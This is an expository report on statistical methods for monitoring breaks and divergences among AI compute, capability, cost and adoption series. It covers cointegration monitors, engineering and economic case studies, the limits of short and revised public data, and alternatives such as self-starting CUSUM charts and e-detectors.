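In Wagner and Wied's simulations, which had two explanatory series and a time trend, breaks were much harder to detect when the residuals were persistent. They calibrated on the first 50 of 200 readings and made the residual wander from then on. They adjusted each limit so that false alarms occurred exactly 5% of the time, which nobody can do with real data. With independent residuals, the fully modified version detected the break in 60% of trials, the integrated version in 51% and the dynamic version in 20%. When 90% of each residual had carried over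 to the next reading before the break, and the shocks were strongly related, detection fell to 5% or 6%, about the same as the false-alarm rate. With 125 calibration readings out of 500, it was still only about 10%. It is therefore hard to distinguish a gap that closes very slowly, as the one between AI revenue and spending on compute might, from one that doesn't close at all.

### Curved relationships and several relationships

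Knorre, Wagner and Grupe (2020), in *Monitoring Cointegrating Polynomial Regressions*, extended Wagner and Wied's procedure to curved relationships, which include squares and higher powers of a series. They also tested two changes to the statistic. One divides the sum of S² over the monitored quarters by the sum over the calibration quarters, as in the last column of the 14-quarter example. This cancels the unknown variance ω², so the analyst doesn't have to estimate it for the statistic. The other uses only recent quarters, so that readings from before the break don't weaken the evidence.

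Combining the two, with a window covering 10% of T, performed best overall. Dividing by the calibration sum reduced false alarms, and the short window reduced delays. Knorre and colleagues also tried boundaries similar to Trapani and Whitehouse's, but some delays became much longer. A boundary that works well with one statistic may therefore work badly with another.

Estimating a curve takes more data than estimating a straight line. With 50 of 200 readings used for calibration, mild autocorrelation and fully modified estimates, the recommended statistic detected a loss of cointegration that began as soon as calibration ended in 20% of trials, after the same adjustment for false alarms. Wagner and Wied's straight-line version detected such a loss in 45% of trials in a similar design. When the break came 100 readings after calibration ended, the recommended statistic detected it in only 5%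 of trials, the same as the false-alarm rate. Knorre and colleagues therefore advise using the longest possible calibration period and the shortest possible monitoring period.

All these methods monitor only one long-run relationship, but four indicator series can have up to three. Sögner and Wagner (2019), in *Monitoring Structural Breaks of the Cointegration Rank in Error Correction Models*, developed monitors for Johansen's system of equations. Their tests cover changes in the number of stable relationships, such as a fall from three to two when one indicator stops moving with the others. They also cover changes that leave the number the same, which could include a switch from revenue following compute to compute following revenue. Sögner later led a project at the Institute for Advanced Studies (IHS) in Vienna from 2022 to 2025. IHS's *Monitoring Structural Change in Vector Error Correction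 Models* describes the project's plan to adapt two existing break tests for the same purpose.

An analyst could also monitor each relationship separately, but would have to raise each monitor's limit to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. *Monitoring cointegration in systems of cointegrating relationships* (2023, in a 2026 volume of *Econometrics and Statistics*) covers monitoring several relationships together.

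### When the calibration period contains a break

Every procedure here assumes that the relationship was stable throughout the calibration period. Knorre and colleagues simulated cases where it wasn't. In the trials below, the residual began to wander either at the end of the calibration period or partway through it. There were 200 readings in total, and the limits gave exactly 5% false alarms.

| Calibration readings | Break after reading | Detected, dividing by ω² | Detected, dividing by calibration sum |
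|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 64% | 61% |
| 100 | 50 | 32% | 17% |
| 150 | 150 | 80% | 77% |
| 150 | 100 | 46% | 26% |
| 150 | 50 | 34% | 16% |

A break inside the calibration period distorts the estimated relationship and makes wandering residuals look normal. The break harms the second statistic more because the early wandering inflates the sum the analyst divides by. Dividing by this sum protects the statistic against false alarms, but it also makes the statistic worse at detecting a break that the analyst has overlooked.

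An overlooked change in slope can have the opposite effect and trigger an alarm too late. A regression of the ECI on log compute that spans the arrival of reasoning models might give a slope of 14.5, midway between about 9 before and 20 after. With log compute growing by 0.175 a quarter, this slope would predict a quarterly gain of 2.5 points, while the index actually gained 3.5. The residual would grow by about a point every quarter, and the monitor would eventually signal a divergence that had happened before monitoring began.

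Analysts can first test whether the calibration period is stable. Wagner and Wied did this with 869 daily readings of the cost of insuring government debt. They calibrated on the first 10% of the data and found that a standard test rejected stationarity for every country once the calibration period covered more than 20%. With a dozen quarterly readings, such a test would often miss a real break, so the analyst would have to choose the start of the calibration period from outside knowledge, such as the date when reasoning models appeared, even if that left very few readings.

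## Where have these methods caught real divergences, and where have they failed?

Engineers who monitor bridges, like analysts who follow AI, need to notice when related readings break their usual pattern, even though all the readings also drift for harmless reasons. *A regime-switching cointegration approach for removing environmental and operational variations* (Shi, Worden and Cross, 2018) cites tests on a bridge in New Mexico, where damage changed the lowest natural frequency, the rate at which the bridge vibrates when disturbed, by 2% to 6%. Air temperature can change such frequencies by 5% to 10%, so an engineer using a control chart of the frequency alone could easily mistake a temperature effect for damage or miss real damage.

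Sensors on the same structure experience the same weather, so some combination of their readings may cancel out its effect. Engineers estimate that combination while the structure is undamaged, usually with Johansen's method, and plot its value, the cointegration residual, on a control chart. They don't have to measure the temperature or even know which outside influences matter.

### Engineering cases with a known event

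Researchers often test these methods on wind turbines. Dao and Staszewski (*Cointegration Modelling for Health and Condition Monitoring of Wind Turbines*, 2022) found that every reported application put the residual on a control chart. Dao (*Condition monitoring of wind turbines based on cointegration analysis*, 2018) did this with gearbox and generator temperatures from a 2-megawatt turbine. Turrisi, Cigada and Zappa (*A cointegration-based approach for automatic anomalies detection in large-scale structures*, 2021) applied cointegration to data from tilt sensors on the steel roof of the Meazza football stadium in Milan.

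Two other studies used deliberately damaged structures. Salvetti, Sbarufatti and colleagues, in *On the performance of a cointegration-based approach for novelty detection*, grew fatigue cracks in two aluminium panels and in the tail of a retired helicopter. Champneys, Rogers and colleagues, in *A Gibbs sampler for removing environmental effects in structural health monitoring features*, analysed recordings from a composite plate in which experimenters had drilled a hole while the temperature varied.

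| Case | Data | Known event | Alarm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine | 3 temperatures, 4,320 ten-minute readings, November 2012 | Gearbox fault logged at reading 1,230, about midday on 9 November | Between readings 1,230 and 1,231 | No rate given; one unexplained alarm at reading 413 |
| Stadium roof | 6 tilt channels, daily means, February 2020 to January 2021 | Snowfall, 28 December 2020 | 28 December | About 5% of calibration readings |
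| Helicopter tail | 45 strain sensors | Crack grows from a 15 mm notch | After 3 mm of growth | No rate given |
| Composite plate | 37 wave measurements, 2,944 one-minute readings | Hole drilled at minute 2,483 | At the onset of damage | No rate given |

The turbine alarm came just after the fault began, which the event log dates to reading 1,230. Dao describes the alarm as coming about 15 minutes before the fault, but that counts back from the shutdown at reading 1,232. An operator would not have seen the alarm until reading 1,231, ten minutes before the shutdown. Generator speed and power fell to zero during the fault, and Dao accepts that an operator could have detected it from those series alone. The alarm at reading 413 could easily be false, since three-sigma limits produce about 12 false alarms in 4,320 independent readings.

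The warning was longer in a four-year record from a commercial turbine in France, where the residual crossed its limit about 12 hours before a gearbox anomaly, but operators would want days or weeks.

The alarm in Milan detected a real change, caused by about 20 centimetres of snow that had settled on the roof and tilted neighbouring sections by different amounts. The residual rose to about 60 times its normal size, while the raw tilt readings rose to only two or three times theirs, comparable to their seasonal changes. When the snow melted, the residual returned to within its limits. Removing the shared drift clearly made the chart more sensitive. However, the engineers installed the sensors to find failing bolts, and no bolt failed during the test. The limits were also too narrow, containing about 95% of calibration readings instead of the intended 99%, which means a false alarm roughly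 every 20 days instead of every 100.

The cracks more closely resemble a slowly widening gap between AI indicators. Salvetti and colleagues detected the crack in one panel after less than 3 mm of growth and in the other after about 4 mm. They could not say how long detection took because nobody had observed exactly when the cracks began to grow. Sunlight on the helicopter's tail caused brief spikes in the residual, so they charted the residual's moving average. The residual also jumped when technicians took one panel out of the test rig and put it back. A similar jump could occur in an AI series when a benchmark's administrators change the test conditions.

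Champneys and colleagues accounted for uncertainty in the estimated relationship, which is greater in short records. They drew thousands of plausible sets of sensor weights and calculated the residual for each. The spread of these residuals, which shows how far the analyst can trust the chart, widened sharply when the damage began.

### Charting several residuals together

An analyst tracking four AI indicators may have up to three residuals to watch. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Damage Detection from Continuous Long-Term Static Response Using Cointegration*, removed the shared drift and then used a MEWMA chart. They report that it identified damage both in a simulation and with monitoring data from a large-span bridge. They located the damage by leaving out one sensor at a time. An AI analyst with three or more indicators could do the same. If the alarm disappears only when adoption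 is left out, adoption is the likely source.

*A Dual-Scheme Cointegration Framework for Condition Monitoring and Fault Detection* (2026) groups series by how many times they must be differenced to become stationary (zero, one or two), estimates the relationships within each group, and calculates the Mahalanobis distance of the residuals. The alarm limit comes from a smoothed distribution of these distances in the calibration data, so it doesn't assume a normal distribution. In numerical case studies, the method gave fewer false alarms than principal component analysis or conventional cointegration.

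The scheme combines two of the tools that AI monitoring would need, but it sorts series into groups using a unit-root test, which could easily misclassify a series with few readings. It would also leave long-run relationships between series in different groups unmonitored.

### Economic cases

Economists have tested these monitoring methods on financial crises. In *Consistent Monitoring of Cointegrating Relationships*, Wagner and Wied (2017) studied two long-run relationships between American house prices and economic fundamentals, using 140 quarters of data from 1976 to 2010. The earliest alarm came in the second quarter of 2003, more than three years before prices began to fall in 2007. The rapid growth of subprime lending in those years is a plausible cause of the divergence.

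This analysis was retrospective. The monitor used fixed estimates from an early calibration period, as a real-time forecaster would have, but Wagner and Wied chose the market and the relationships after the crash. The alarm date also varied with the relationship and with which of three estimators they used, and 2003 was the earliest result. A forecaster at the time could not have known which combination to trust. The alarm would have shown that prices no longer followed their old relationship with fundamentals, but not when they would fall.

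In their earlier paper, Wagner and Wied monitored the daily cost of insuring the government debt of Austria, Cyprus, France and Germany from April 2009 to August 2012. They used five maturities for each country, and the monitor signalled in all 20 series. Most breaks dated from the summer or autumn of 2010, almost a year before the cost surged in the summer of 2011. This test was also retrospective, and it had no stable series for comparison, so it could not show how often the monitor would signal when nothing had changed.

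The same procedure found breaks in monthly real exchange rates between Germany and other early members of the euro. A real exchange rate compares two countries' price levels after converting them into the same currency. If goods cost about the same everywhere in the long run, the rate is stationary and works as a cointegration residual whose slope comes from theory.

The monitor detected breaks before the euro-area crisis in every country except Portugal, which was one of the main crisis countries, along with Greece, Ireland and Spain. It therefore gave advance signals in three of these four countries and in all six of the others. The breaks may have been real, but they did not separate the countries heading for the worst trouble from the rest, so this analysis, which is also retrospective, is weaker evidence of an early warning than it sounds.

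### Changing regimes and curved relationships

The Z24 Bridge in Switzerland is a standard test case because engineers monitored it for about a year and then damaged it on purpose before demolition. Shi and colleagues calibrated an ordinary cointegration model on 1,500 readings of the bridge's first four natural frequencies. The residual looked largely stationary, but it barely reacted to the damage. The relationship between the frequencies changes in very cold weather, so one straight line did not fit both warm and cold periods. Without a known damage date, the failure would have been hard to notice, because a stationary residual is what an analyst hopes to see.

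Shi and colleagues then allowed the relationship to change at a threshold temperature. They sorted the calibration readings by temperature, tried many dividing points, and estimated a separate relationship on each side. They kept the division that gave the most stationary residual, as the Gregory–Hansen test does with dates. The best dividing point was 0.98°C, and the new residual shifted sharply as soon as the damage began.

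The repair was incomplete, because the residual still briefly crossed its limits several times before the damage. It also drifted upward during the warmer months, possibly because the calibration readings came from the cold season and the bridge behaves differently in the heat. Adding a second dividing point made the residual steadier. Unlike ordinary cointegration, this method needs temperature readings, and it assumes that only one outside variable causes the switch.

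An analyst could allow for a similar switch in the ECI's growth when reasoning models arrived. But a bridge's temperature crosses 1°C many times in a winter, so engineers see both regimes repeatedly and can check their estimates. The AI series changed regime only once and may never change back, and an analyst could not have predicted the new relationship from the earlier data.

### Unequal variance

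When a residual's mean stays constant but its scatter changes with the seasons, fixed control limits are too narrow in noisy periods and too wide in quiet ones. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for half the year and 2 for the other half. The overall standard deviation is then 1.58, which puts three-sigma limits 4.74 from the mean. In the noisy half, about 1.8% of readings fall outside the limits by chance, nearly seven times the intended 0.27%. In the quiet half, false alarms almost disappear, but the mean must shift by nearly five standard deviations before any single reading is likely to fall outside the limits.

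Turrisi and colleagues used daily means partly because daily temperature cycles caused most of the changing variance. Averaging slows detection somewhat, since the chart gets one reading a day instead of 144. Another remedy is to rescale the residual to keep its variance constant. According to Shi and colleagues, one such attempt moved the problem into the tails of the distribution, which made the usual alarm limits invalid.

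AI indicators could have the same problem. For example, revenue growth may become less erratic as companies mature. Control limits calibrated on the early years would then be too wide to detect a later change.

### Slow damage in the calibration data

Cointegration removes any trend that the series share in a fixed proportion during calibration, whatever its cause. If a crack is already growing during calibration, the method can remove the trend it causes along with the harmless ones.

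Salvetti and colleagues tested this with simulated strain readings from a cracked panel. When calibration ended before the crack began to grow, the alarm came after 1.4 mm of growth. They then extended the calibration period in steps, from 10% to 80% of the record. The more crack growth it included, the later the alarm came. The method still raised an alarm eventually because cracks accelerate. As the crack lengthened, the relationship between nearby and distant sensors kept changing, and the old weights no longer cancelled the crack's effect.

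A monitor calibrated during a steady divergence will not detect it while the pace holds. The invented index from earlier gains 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute, or 3.5 points a quarter. Suppose something unrelated to compute subtracts one point every quarter throughout the calibration period. The regression then finds a slope of about 14.3 instead of 20, and the residual stays flat for as long as the loss continues. The monitor would signal only if the loss stopped or changed pace, and an analyst might then mistake the recovery for the divergence.

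### Why published successes overstate performance

In most of these studies, researchers were proposing or extending a method and tested it on a record they knew contained an event. They also had many settings to choose. Dao warns that including the wrong number of past readings in the model can cause false alarms. Salvetti and colleagues note that the detection time can depend on where calibration ends and how long the moving average is. The more combinations of settings a researcher tries, the more likely one is to signal shortly before the event by luck.

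There are also fewer successes than papers, because at least two other publications analyse Dao's 30-day turbine record and so add little independent evidence. Failures are harder to find. The clearest one here, on the Z24 Bridge, appeared in a paper that also offered a remedy, and researchers who find a failure but no remedy have less reason to publish.

These case studies therefore show that the methods can work, but they can't show how often. To estimate that, someone would have to fix the settings in advance and apply the methods to many structures or markets, including ones where nothing went wrong.

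### Do the successes carry over to AI?

The engineering results depend on a reversal in the data as well as a large number of readings. During calibration in Milan, the temperature rose until summer and then fell, and the tilt readings followed it both ways, which is good evidence that the sensors respond to a common cause. Compute, capability and revenue have mostly just risen, so calibrating on them is like calibrating the stadium roof only from February to July. A temporary fall in AI investment would be more informative about these relationships than several more years of steady growth.

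Physical relationships also tend to last. Steel expands with heat in much the same way every year, so engineers have reason to inspect a structure when they see a lasting change in the residual. A change in the relationship between compute and capability could come from ordinary progress in training methods. The economic cases are closer to AI, because house prices and exchange rates also depend on what people do. But even with 140 quarters of housing data, far more than exist for any AI series, the alarm date varied with the estimator.

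Engineers can usually find out what caused an alarm. In Milan, for example, snow explained it. An AI analyst could check whether a company had changed how it reports revenue or whether a benchmark had new rules, but much of the other evidence is confidential. Without a confirmed cause, the analyst can't tell whether the alarm was false, and so can't use it to decide how to set the next limit.

There are also few known breaks to test an AI monitor on. The arrival of reasoning models is the obvious candidate, but everyone who designs a monitor now knows about it and can choose settings that catch it. Salvetti and colleagues tested their method on simulated cracks before real ones, and AI analysts could also start with simulations. They could generate indicator series as short and noisy as the real ones, add a break to half of them, and fix the monitor's settings before looking at the results.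 The series without breaks would give a false-alarm rate, and the others would show how many breaks the monitor catches and how long it takes.

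## Are the AI series long and regular enough, and what can be done if they are not?

The wind turbine in Dao's study produced 4,320 readings in a month. Public data on AI compute, capability, cost and adoption overlap for only about three years, and some of these series gain a new value only when a developer releases a better model.

### The public series

Researchers publish AI growth rates more often than regular readings that an analyst could chart. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* is the best regular source for compute. Its data start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google, and 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so they cover all five companies for only about ten quarters. For capability, METR updated its time horizons in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

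Adoption has the most frequent official data. The US Census Bureau has asked firms about their use of AI every two weeks since September 2023. European figures are much sparser, and the Federal Reserve's *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* reports them for only two years.

| Series | Begins | New readings | Usable readings | Level or growth | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
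| Frontier training compute (Epoch AI) | 2020 for the current trend | When a larger run appears | At most 27 quarters | 5× a year; largest known run about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations | 4× to 6× a year (90%) |
| Computing power of AI chips sold (Epoch AI) | 2022 to 2024, by company | Quarterly | About 10 for all five companies | 2.5× a year since 2024 | None with the headline rate |
| ECI (Epoch AI) | March 2023 | With each record | 18 records to June 2026 | 166 in September 2026, since passed | About 3 points either way (90%) |
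| Time horizon (METR) | 2019 | When METR tests a model | 11 records in the January 2026 revision | About a working week | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Chip performance per dollar (Epoch AI) | 2023 | Quarterly | About 14 | 1.49× a year | None with the headline rate |
| US firms using AI (Census Bureau) | September 2023 | Every two weeks | About 80 | Under 4% at first, about 10% in autumn 2025 | Standard error with each reading |
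| Euro-area firms using AI (Federal Reserve) | 2023 | Yearly | 2 | 8.8%, then 14.4% | None given |

Cost is the weakest of the four. Chip performance per dollar shows what developers pay for hardware, not what customers pay for a given level of AI performance. Estimates of the customer price come from separate studies that report rates of decline.

All four kinds of indicator are available for 12 quarters, from the last quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2026. An analyst who calibrates only on the period since reasoning models arrived has eight quarters, which makes the T² limit for four series more than nine times what it would be if the true parameters were known.

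New series are appearing, but they will take time to become usable. Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. A series changing that quickly does not yet have a normal period to calibrate on.

### Series that record only the best model

Analysts usually turn capability data into a frontier series, which changes only when a new model beats the best so far. Poleg does this with METR's results in *The Task Horizon*, and also with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute since 2010.

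Control charts and cointegration tests normally assume evenly spaced readings. Between September 2024 and June 2026, ECI records came between 16 and 104 days apart. Converting them to quarterly values makes the result depend on whether a model comes out just before or just after a quarter ends. Gemini 2.5 Pro set a record on 31 March 2025, so the frontier gained 2.0 points in the first quarter of that year and 2.9 in the second. If Google had released the model one day later, the gains would have been 0 and 4.8.

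A record also cannot fall. If progress stops, no new records arrive, and a CUSUM that takes one reading per record will never signal. Quarterly readings would show zero growth, but that may be weak evidence that progress has stopped. Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026 showed no new record for 84 days. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that about two weeks later, two models had passed the old record.

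One alternative is to chart the waiting time between records. ECI records came 53 days apart on average. If they arrived at random at that rate, 5% of waits would last more than 158 days and 1% more than 244. A waiting-time chart would take five to eight months to detect a complete halt, depending on which limit is used. The gaps were more regular than random arrivals, which might justify a tighter limit, but there are only 12 of them.

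Taking the maximum also favours models whose scores happen to be too high. Recent ECI records have 90% intervals that imply a standard error of about 2 points. If three equally capable models have independent errors of that size, the best score will be 1.7 points too high on average. With ten such models, it will be 3.1 points too high. Releasing ten models instead of three can therefore raise the measured frontier by 1.4 points, or about five weeks of normal progress, even if the models are no better.

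The error then carries over to later readings. Suppose the true frontier gains 3.5 points every quarter, and one record is 4 points too high but later scores are accurate. The measured gains are 7.5 points in that quarter, 0 in the next and 3 in the one after. A chart might signal a surge followed by a stall, although the true pace never changed.

The measured frontier also depends on which models evaluators test. In May 2026, METR had no estimate for GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 Pro had set an ECI record two weeks earlier. Two capability series can therefore diverge just because they cover different models.

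### Errors that models share

The published intervals that an analyst might use to estimate a series' normal scatter can be very wide. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, that range covers about 16 months of progress. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that one more or one fewer task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

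Much of this uncertainty is common to all the models, because they face the same tasks and an error in a task's length affects every model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length. The factor is 4 where METR's researchers had to estimate the length themselves. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although doubling times barely changed.

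METR calculates each model's interval separately, as if it had drawn a new set of tasks for that model. The intervals therefore overstate the uncertainty in the difference between two models, the quantity used in a chart of growth. Epoch AI's method for the ECI is better suited to measuring this uncertainty, because it resamples the data 500 times and refits the trend each time. An analyst could use those samples to calculate the uncertainty in any change, taking into account the errors that models share.

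### More rows without more information

Interpolating a short series to daily values can make it look longer, but it adds no new measurements. Suppose 12 quarterly growth readings have a standard deviation of 1 point. Their average then has a standard error of 1/√12, or 0.29. Drawing straight lines between the readings produces about 1,092 daily values. If software treats these as independent, the standard error falls to 0.03, and a t-statistic of 2 becomes 19. Interpolation also uses future data, because the analyst can't draw a line through August until the September reading arrives.

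Repeating the last value until a new one arrives avoids using future data but still gives false precision. The Federal Reserve's monthly figures for British AI supercomputers have 57 rows between November 2020 and July 2025 but only five different values, one of which repeats for 28 months. The data cover only an estimated 10% to 20% of world capacity, so the flat stretches could result from gaps in coverage.

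Even genuine extra readings do little for a cointegration test if the calendar period stays the same. Shiller and Perron showed in 1985 that the power of a random-walk test depends mainly on the years covered, and Hakkio and Rush extended the point to cointegration in 1991. A rough calculation shows why. If a gap between two series tends to close by half over a period called its half-life, the average test statistic is approximately

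−0.59 × √(years covered / half-life in years).

The number of readings does not appear in the formula. Monthly readings are three times as numerous as quarterly ones, but a gap closes by only about a third as much between them, so each one is less informative. For a half-life of one year, the average statistics are:

| Readings | 3 years | 12 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | −1.00 | −2.00 | −3.16 |
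| Quarterly | −1.02 | −2.04 | −3.22 |
| Daily | −1.02 | −2.04 | −3.22 |

For two series without drift, the 5% critical value is −3.34. The average test statistic reaches it after about 32 half-lives, when the test has roughly an even chance of detecting a relationship that exists. To reach that point with three years of AI data, the gap between the series would have to halve about every five weeks. Four series with a time trend need about 57 half-lives. These figures are only a guide because they ignore the effect of estimating the slope, but more accurate ones would not make up for having only three years of data.

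More frequent measurements still give a better estimate of the scatter and can shorten the delay in detecting a sudden jump. The Census Bureau's survey does this for AI adoption because it collects new answers every two weeks.

Product cycles further reduce the information in the series. According to Epoch AI, chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. Ten quarters may contain little more than one such cycle. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in chip sales has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and could be a lull between generations. A monitor calibrated during the Blackwell upswing could easily signal a false divergence during the next lull.

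The Stanford Digital Economy Lab avoids this problem by using economic series that typically begin in 1997. Its simulations refit the trend to artificial histories, so the results include the uncertainty in the trend, which the lab can estimate from more than two decades of data. However, its indicators respond to AI only after AI has affected the wider economy.

### When past values change

Epoch AI estimates the ECI's model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together, so a new test result can change the scores of models released months earlier. Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026 gave GPT-5.6 Sol 161.06 points, and by the middle of the month Jaeho Lee gave it 162. That change is small, but Claude Fable 5 held the record in the September table by only 0.9 points over Claude Opus 5, so a revision of similar size could change which models count as records.

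METR's revisions have been much larger. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and moved the tests to new software. The 50% horizons changed as follows:

| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

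GPT-4 1106 and GPT-5 were 4.0 doublings apart on the old estimates and 5.9 on the new ones. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes most of the change to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and thinks the new suite probably measures a slightly different trend.

An analyst who appended new values to the old ones would see a sudden acceleration. For GPT-5, the revision alone is equivalent to nearly three months of progress. A conversion factor would not fix this, because the revision raised some models' values and lowered others'. The analyst has to recalibrate the chart on the new estimates, which may also change whether it would have signalled in the past.

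Further changes followed within the year. In March, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks in a November update.

Headline growth rates need the same care. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that total AI computing capacity had grown 3.3× a year since 2022 (*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, 2026). In October, it reported that the capacity of chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5× a year since 2024. The later figure leaves out the surge of 2023 and measures new capacity instead of the total. Treating both figures as one series would show a slowdown that partly reflects the change of definition.

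Economists deal with revisions by keeping every past release of a series, each called a vintage. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia maintains such an archive for American economic data. To test a monitor of AI indicators fairly, an analyst should step through the vintages in order, calibrate the monitor only on the data available at each date, and record any alarm before opening the next release.

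METR plots models by release date but publishes its results later. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and METR added it 77 days later, on 3 February 2026. For Claude Opus 4.6, the delay was 15 days. A test that uses the release date as the date each time horizon became known can therefore appear to give a warning several weeks before anyone could have received it.

### Starting without a long calibration period

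Douglas Hawkins published a self-starting CUSUM in 1987 for processes with little past data. It compares each reading with the mean and standard deviation of all earlier ones, so calibration continues during monitoring. For reading n, the analyst calculates

t = √((n − 1)/n) × (reading − earlier mean) / earlier standard deviation.

If nothing has changed and the readings are normal and independent, t follows a t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. The analyst converts it to the z-score with the same probability and adds that to an ordinary CUSUM. A reading two standard deviations above the earlier mean gets a z-score of 1.4 after four readings and 1.8 after 20, because the mean and standard deviation are estimated less precisely from fewer readings.

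Because a self-starting chart updates its baseline with each reading, a real shift gradually becomes part of the baseline. Suppose the mean rises by one standard deviation after eight quarters. The first new reading is one standard deviation above the baseline mean, but after eight shifted readings the gap has fallen to half a standard deviation, and a CUSUM with k = 0.5 stops growing. Without noise, its total peaks at about 1.8, far below the usual threshold of 5. Even with 20 readings before the shift, the peak is only about 4.1. A self-starting chart can detect a large break early in a short record, but it will probably miss a moderate one.

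Adams and MacKay's Bayesian online change-point detection (2007) assigns a probability to every possible date of the last break instead of relying on one calibration period. With each new reading, it raises the probability of the dates under which that reading was likely and lowers the others. It also allows for a new break at each step, at a rate the analyst chooses.

Suppose a long-stable gap has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that after a break the new mean could be anywhere within a few units of zero (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3). The next two readings are both 2.5. The probability that a break has occurred depends strongly on the assumed rate:

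| Assumed rate of breaks | After one reading | After two readings |
|---|---|---|
| One in 20 quarters | 22% | 83% |
| One in 100 quarters | 5% | 48% |

The method directly gives forecasters a probability and likely dates for the break. But they can't determine which row to use from a three-year record with one obvious break. The basic method also doesn't guarantee any particular false-alarm rate, so the analyst would still have to check the rate by simulation.

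### Models for irregular readings

A state-space model represents the true frontier as a level that moves all the time but is visible only occasionally, and with error. Before each new reading, the model forecasts the level and widens its uncertainty according to how much time has passed. It then moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading. That fraction is

(P + qd) / (P + qd + r),

where P is the variance of the last estimate, q is the variance that the level gains per month, d is the number of months since the last reading, and r is the variance of the measurement error.

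Suppose P = 1, q = 0.5 and r = 3, and a new model scores 4 points above the forecast. If the last reading was two weeks ago, the surprise is 1.9 standard deviations and the estimate rises by 1.2 points. If it was three and a half months ago, the surprise is 1.7 standard deviations and the estimate rises by 1.9 points. The analyst can plot these standardised surprises on a control chart without interpolating.

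State-space models can also combine monthly, quarterly and irregular series, and can include AI models that didn't set a record. Epoch AI's table has well over a hundred of these AI models, and an analyst could use them to estimate the frontier without relying on the single highest score.

However, the analyst has to estimate q and r, and it is hard to separate real movement from measurement error with only a few noisy readings. In short records the best-fitting value of q is often exactly zero, which turns the model back into a fixed trend line. The analyst must also use only the estimates available at each date, not the smoothed estimates that most software also offers, which use later readings to revise earlier levels.

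### Pooling developers

If several developers share the same relationship between revenue and compute, an analyst can estimate it from their combined data. Epoch AI already tracks spending by both Anthropic and OpenAI. It reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

The gain depends on how independent the developers are. They buy similar chips, draw on the same investors and respond to each other's releases. If the errors of N developers all have a correlation of ρ with one another, together they provide as much information as

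N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent developers. Five developers count as five when ρ is 0, as 1.7 when it is 0.5, and as 1.2 when it is 0.8. Economists met this problem when they pooled exchange rates from many countries. O'Connell showed in 1998 that ignoring the correlation could raise the false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test to as much as 50%.

Developers' spending on compute also grows at different rates, 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI. If an analyst fitted one common growth rate, halfway between these on a log scale, Anthropic would move about 15% further above the line every year even if neither developer's growth rate changed. Giving each developer its own trend fixes this but uses up some of the extra data.

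Pooling works best for finding a break at one company, because the other companies show normal conditions and shared shocks cancel out. It helps much less with a break across the whole industry, where several companies may provide little more evidence than one.

### Limiting false alarms with weaker assumptions

Most of the charts need normally distributed readings or a good estimate of their scatter to achieve their stated false-alarm rate. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo's e-detectors replace these assumptions with a betting argument. Suppose the gap between two indicators, x, always lies between −1 and 1, and its expected value is zero or less while the relationship holds. Each quarter, the analyst places an imaginary bet that multiplies the stake by 1 + λx, where λ is between 0 and 1. While the relationship holds, the bet makes no profit on average.

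The analyst adds one new unit to the stake every quarter and keeps all the earlier bets running:

Mₜ = (Mₜ₋₁ + 1) × (1 + λxₜ).

If nothing has changed, the total M grows by at most one unit a quarter on average. If the analyst raises an alarm when M reaches 100, the mean time to a false alarm is therefore at least 100 quarters. This holds for any distribution within the bounds, even if the scatter changes over time.

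The guarantee makes the detector slow. If the gap moves to 0.5 and stays there, M reaches 100 in the 14th quarter with λ = 0.5. Raising λ to 0.9 shortens this to 10 quarters, but a single reading of −1 would then erase 90% of the total. If the bounds are three standard deviations from the mean, a move to 0.5 is a shift of 1.5 standard deviations. A CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate would detect that shift in about 3.5 quarters, provided its own assumptions held. Lowering the e-detector's threshold to 20 shortens its delay at λ = 0.5 to eight quarters but guarantees only five years between false alarms. Shin and colleagues also combine several values of λ, so the analyst doesn't have to guess the size of the shift.

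These assumptions are weaker, but AI data could still violate them. If gaps tend to persist from one quarter to the next, a positive gap predicts another, and the bets can make money even when nothing has changed. The analyst would have to bet on forecast errors instead. The guarantee also requires the analyst to specify the normal gap in advance. Estimating it from 12 quarters brings back the calibration error, so for AI the normal relationship would have to come from an outside argument, such as a limit on how long a developer's spending on compute can grow faster than its revenue.

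## What have trend-break tests on AI capability found so far?

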